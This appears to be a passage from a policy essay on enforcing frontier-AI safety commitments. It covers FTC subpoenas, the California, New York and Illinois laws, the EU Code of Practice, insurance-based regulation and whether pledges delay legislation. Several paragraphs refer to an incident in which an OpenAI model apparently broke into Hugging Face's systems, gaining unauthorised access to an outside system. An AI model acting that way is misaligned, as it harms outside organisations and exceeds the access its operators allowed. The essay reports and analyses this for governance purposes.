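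The FTC usually responds to a company's first broken promise with an order rather than a large fine. In 2012, after accusing Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users, it issued an order that made keeping such promises a legal obligation. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean either company broke the law.

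The inquiry gives the companies' public statements more weight than they had when President Trump presented the accord. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

Enforcing deception law, however, gives lawyers a reason to make the next pledge vaguer, because a company that promises nothing can't break its word. Deception law also fits the 2026 incidents poorly, because Hugging Face wasn't harmed by relying on anything OpenAI had promised its customers. The FTC's power over unfair practices doesn't require a promise. It covers practices that cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that greater benefits don't outweigh, but the FTC would have to show that the people harmed were consumers.

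### State laws that turn practice into duty

Three US states have made parts of the voluntary system compulsory for large developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Also required to report |
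| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and protects employees who raise concerns. A large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company could publish a framework and then ignore it without breaking any law. The state's attorney general enforces the California law, and violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to TensorFeed.

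New York's Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

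Making a company's own framework enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If a court treated only the newer document as the framework the law covers, OpenAI could drop those extra practices without penalty.

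The duties to report incidents are narrow. According to Booth, companies in California and New York must report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. By that account, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, said the threshold was so high that companies would report only the most serious incidents.

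A lower reporting threshold would bring in more unimportant reports for regulators to sort through. But regulators could learn from a model breaking into another company's systems, much as air accident investigators learn from near misses. California could also require a short confidential report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage.

### What signing the EU Code gives a company

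The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice originated in the AI Act, which required the AI Office to encourage such a code. The office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

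The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the third applies only to providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under this third chapter, those providers should write a safety framework, evaluate their models, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

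Companies could sign individual chapters of the Code. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign any chapter, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Until Europe's standards bodies publish formal standards, a signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties. This is a practical advantage because the AI Office already knows what to check. The Commission can still investigate a signatory, and if a company signs and does nothing, the Commission has a written list of what it failed to do. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

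The incident rules are stricter than California's. A signatory should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear to what extent this applies to models a company is still testing internally. OpenAI says its framework covers models it has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor test of these duties because OpenAI disclosed it 12 days before the Commission gained its powers to enforce them.

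The AI Office's powers to investigate and fine companies make the Code the most dependable of the texts that companies have signed, because officials can obtain evidence that a company would rather withhold. But these powers can establish only that a company followed the rules, and compliance will not reveal a danger that the Code's testing methods miss.

### Whether insurers could police safety

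An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. But insurance also makes customers less careful because someone else will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's influence outweighs the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

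The argument starts with companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might do. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most what it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It wouldn't spend $300 million to remove the danger, even though the public would benefit.

Now suppose a law requires the developer to carry $50 billion of cover. The insurer's expected payout is $500 million, so it could cut the premium by up to that much if the developer took the precaution. The $300 million precaution would then pay for itself. The developer wouldn't buy that much insurance voluntarily, since most of it would protect other people.

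The result holds only if the insurer can see the precaution. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way and the developer will save its $300 million. An insurer therefore needs much the same access as an auditor. Insurance also depends on courts holding developers liable, which is still uncertain. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer crime law through the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

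Trout concludes that insurance works best against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. He favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, with one specialised insurer covering a few large developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. One developer's accident would then cost its rivals money, so they would want the mutual to inspect that developer closely. Trout would also bar developers from using only a captive, an insurer the company owns, because the company would still bear the risk.

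Other scholars doubt that insurers would do this well. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking to avoid liability. With frontier AI, there have also been too few catastrophes to calculate a premium. One supplier's mistake could also cause losses for several policyholders at once, as the Irregular cases suggest.

Insurance is therefore the least ready of these ways to enforce a commitment. It needs a law requiring it, clearer liability and reliable inspections. If all three existed, an insurer could collect accident data from across the industry. That data would help coalitions show that their work prevents harm, which is the claim they find hardest to support.

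### Whether pledges prepare law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that legislators can't write good rules for practices that don't exist yet. In their view, companies try something, others copy it, and legislators then require what works. Critics answer that a pledge lets politicians announce action without passing a law, and that companies use the time to weaken any later law.

Safety frameworks fit the supporters' account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, the Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to write their own, and California made publication compulsory from January 2026, less than two and a half years after the first. Legislators could work from frameworks that companies had already published.

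The EU, by contrast, didn't need a pledge before deciding to legislate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first White House pledge. Voluntary practice did help with the details, because the Code's drafters could borrow from companies' frameworks.

The critics have more evidence in Washington. The Biden administration called its pledges a bridge to government action, and an executive order in October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More than three years after the companies promised to act until regulation arrived, Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens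 controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

This doesn't prove that pledges caused the delay, since Congress has struggled to pass technology laws for years and might have done no more without them. The companies' responses to particular bills are better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the White House and Seoul commitments when they opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said publicly that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that became law.

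In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments to "enact safety and security requirements". A company can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. But the critics' explanation is better when a company lobbies against a legal duty to do what it has already promised.

Pledges seem to have helped legislators who already wanted to act, mainly by giving them wording and examples. They have done much less to persuade those who didn't. The first practices to become law, such as publishing a framework, were also relatively easy for companies to carry out. No US state has yet required companies to keep the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks they can't reduce.

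Audits will be an unusually clear test, because Illinois passed its audit requirement two months before the companies signed the accord. The accord's auditors can start at least a year before the Illinois audits become compulsory. If they publish their methods and explain what access they needed, Illinois can use that work in 2028. But the accord will have delayed the law if the companies keep those methods private and then argue that auditing is too immature to require.
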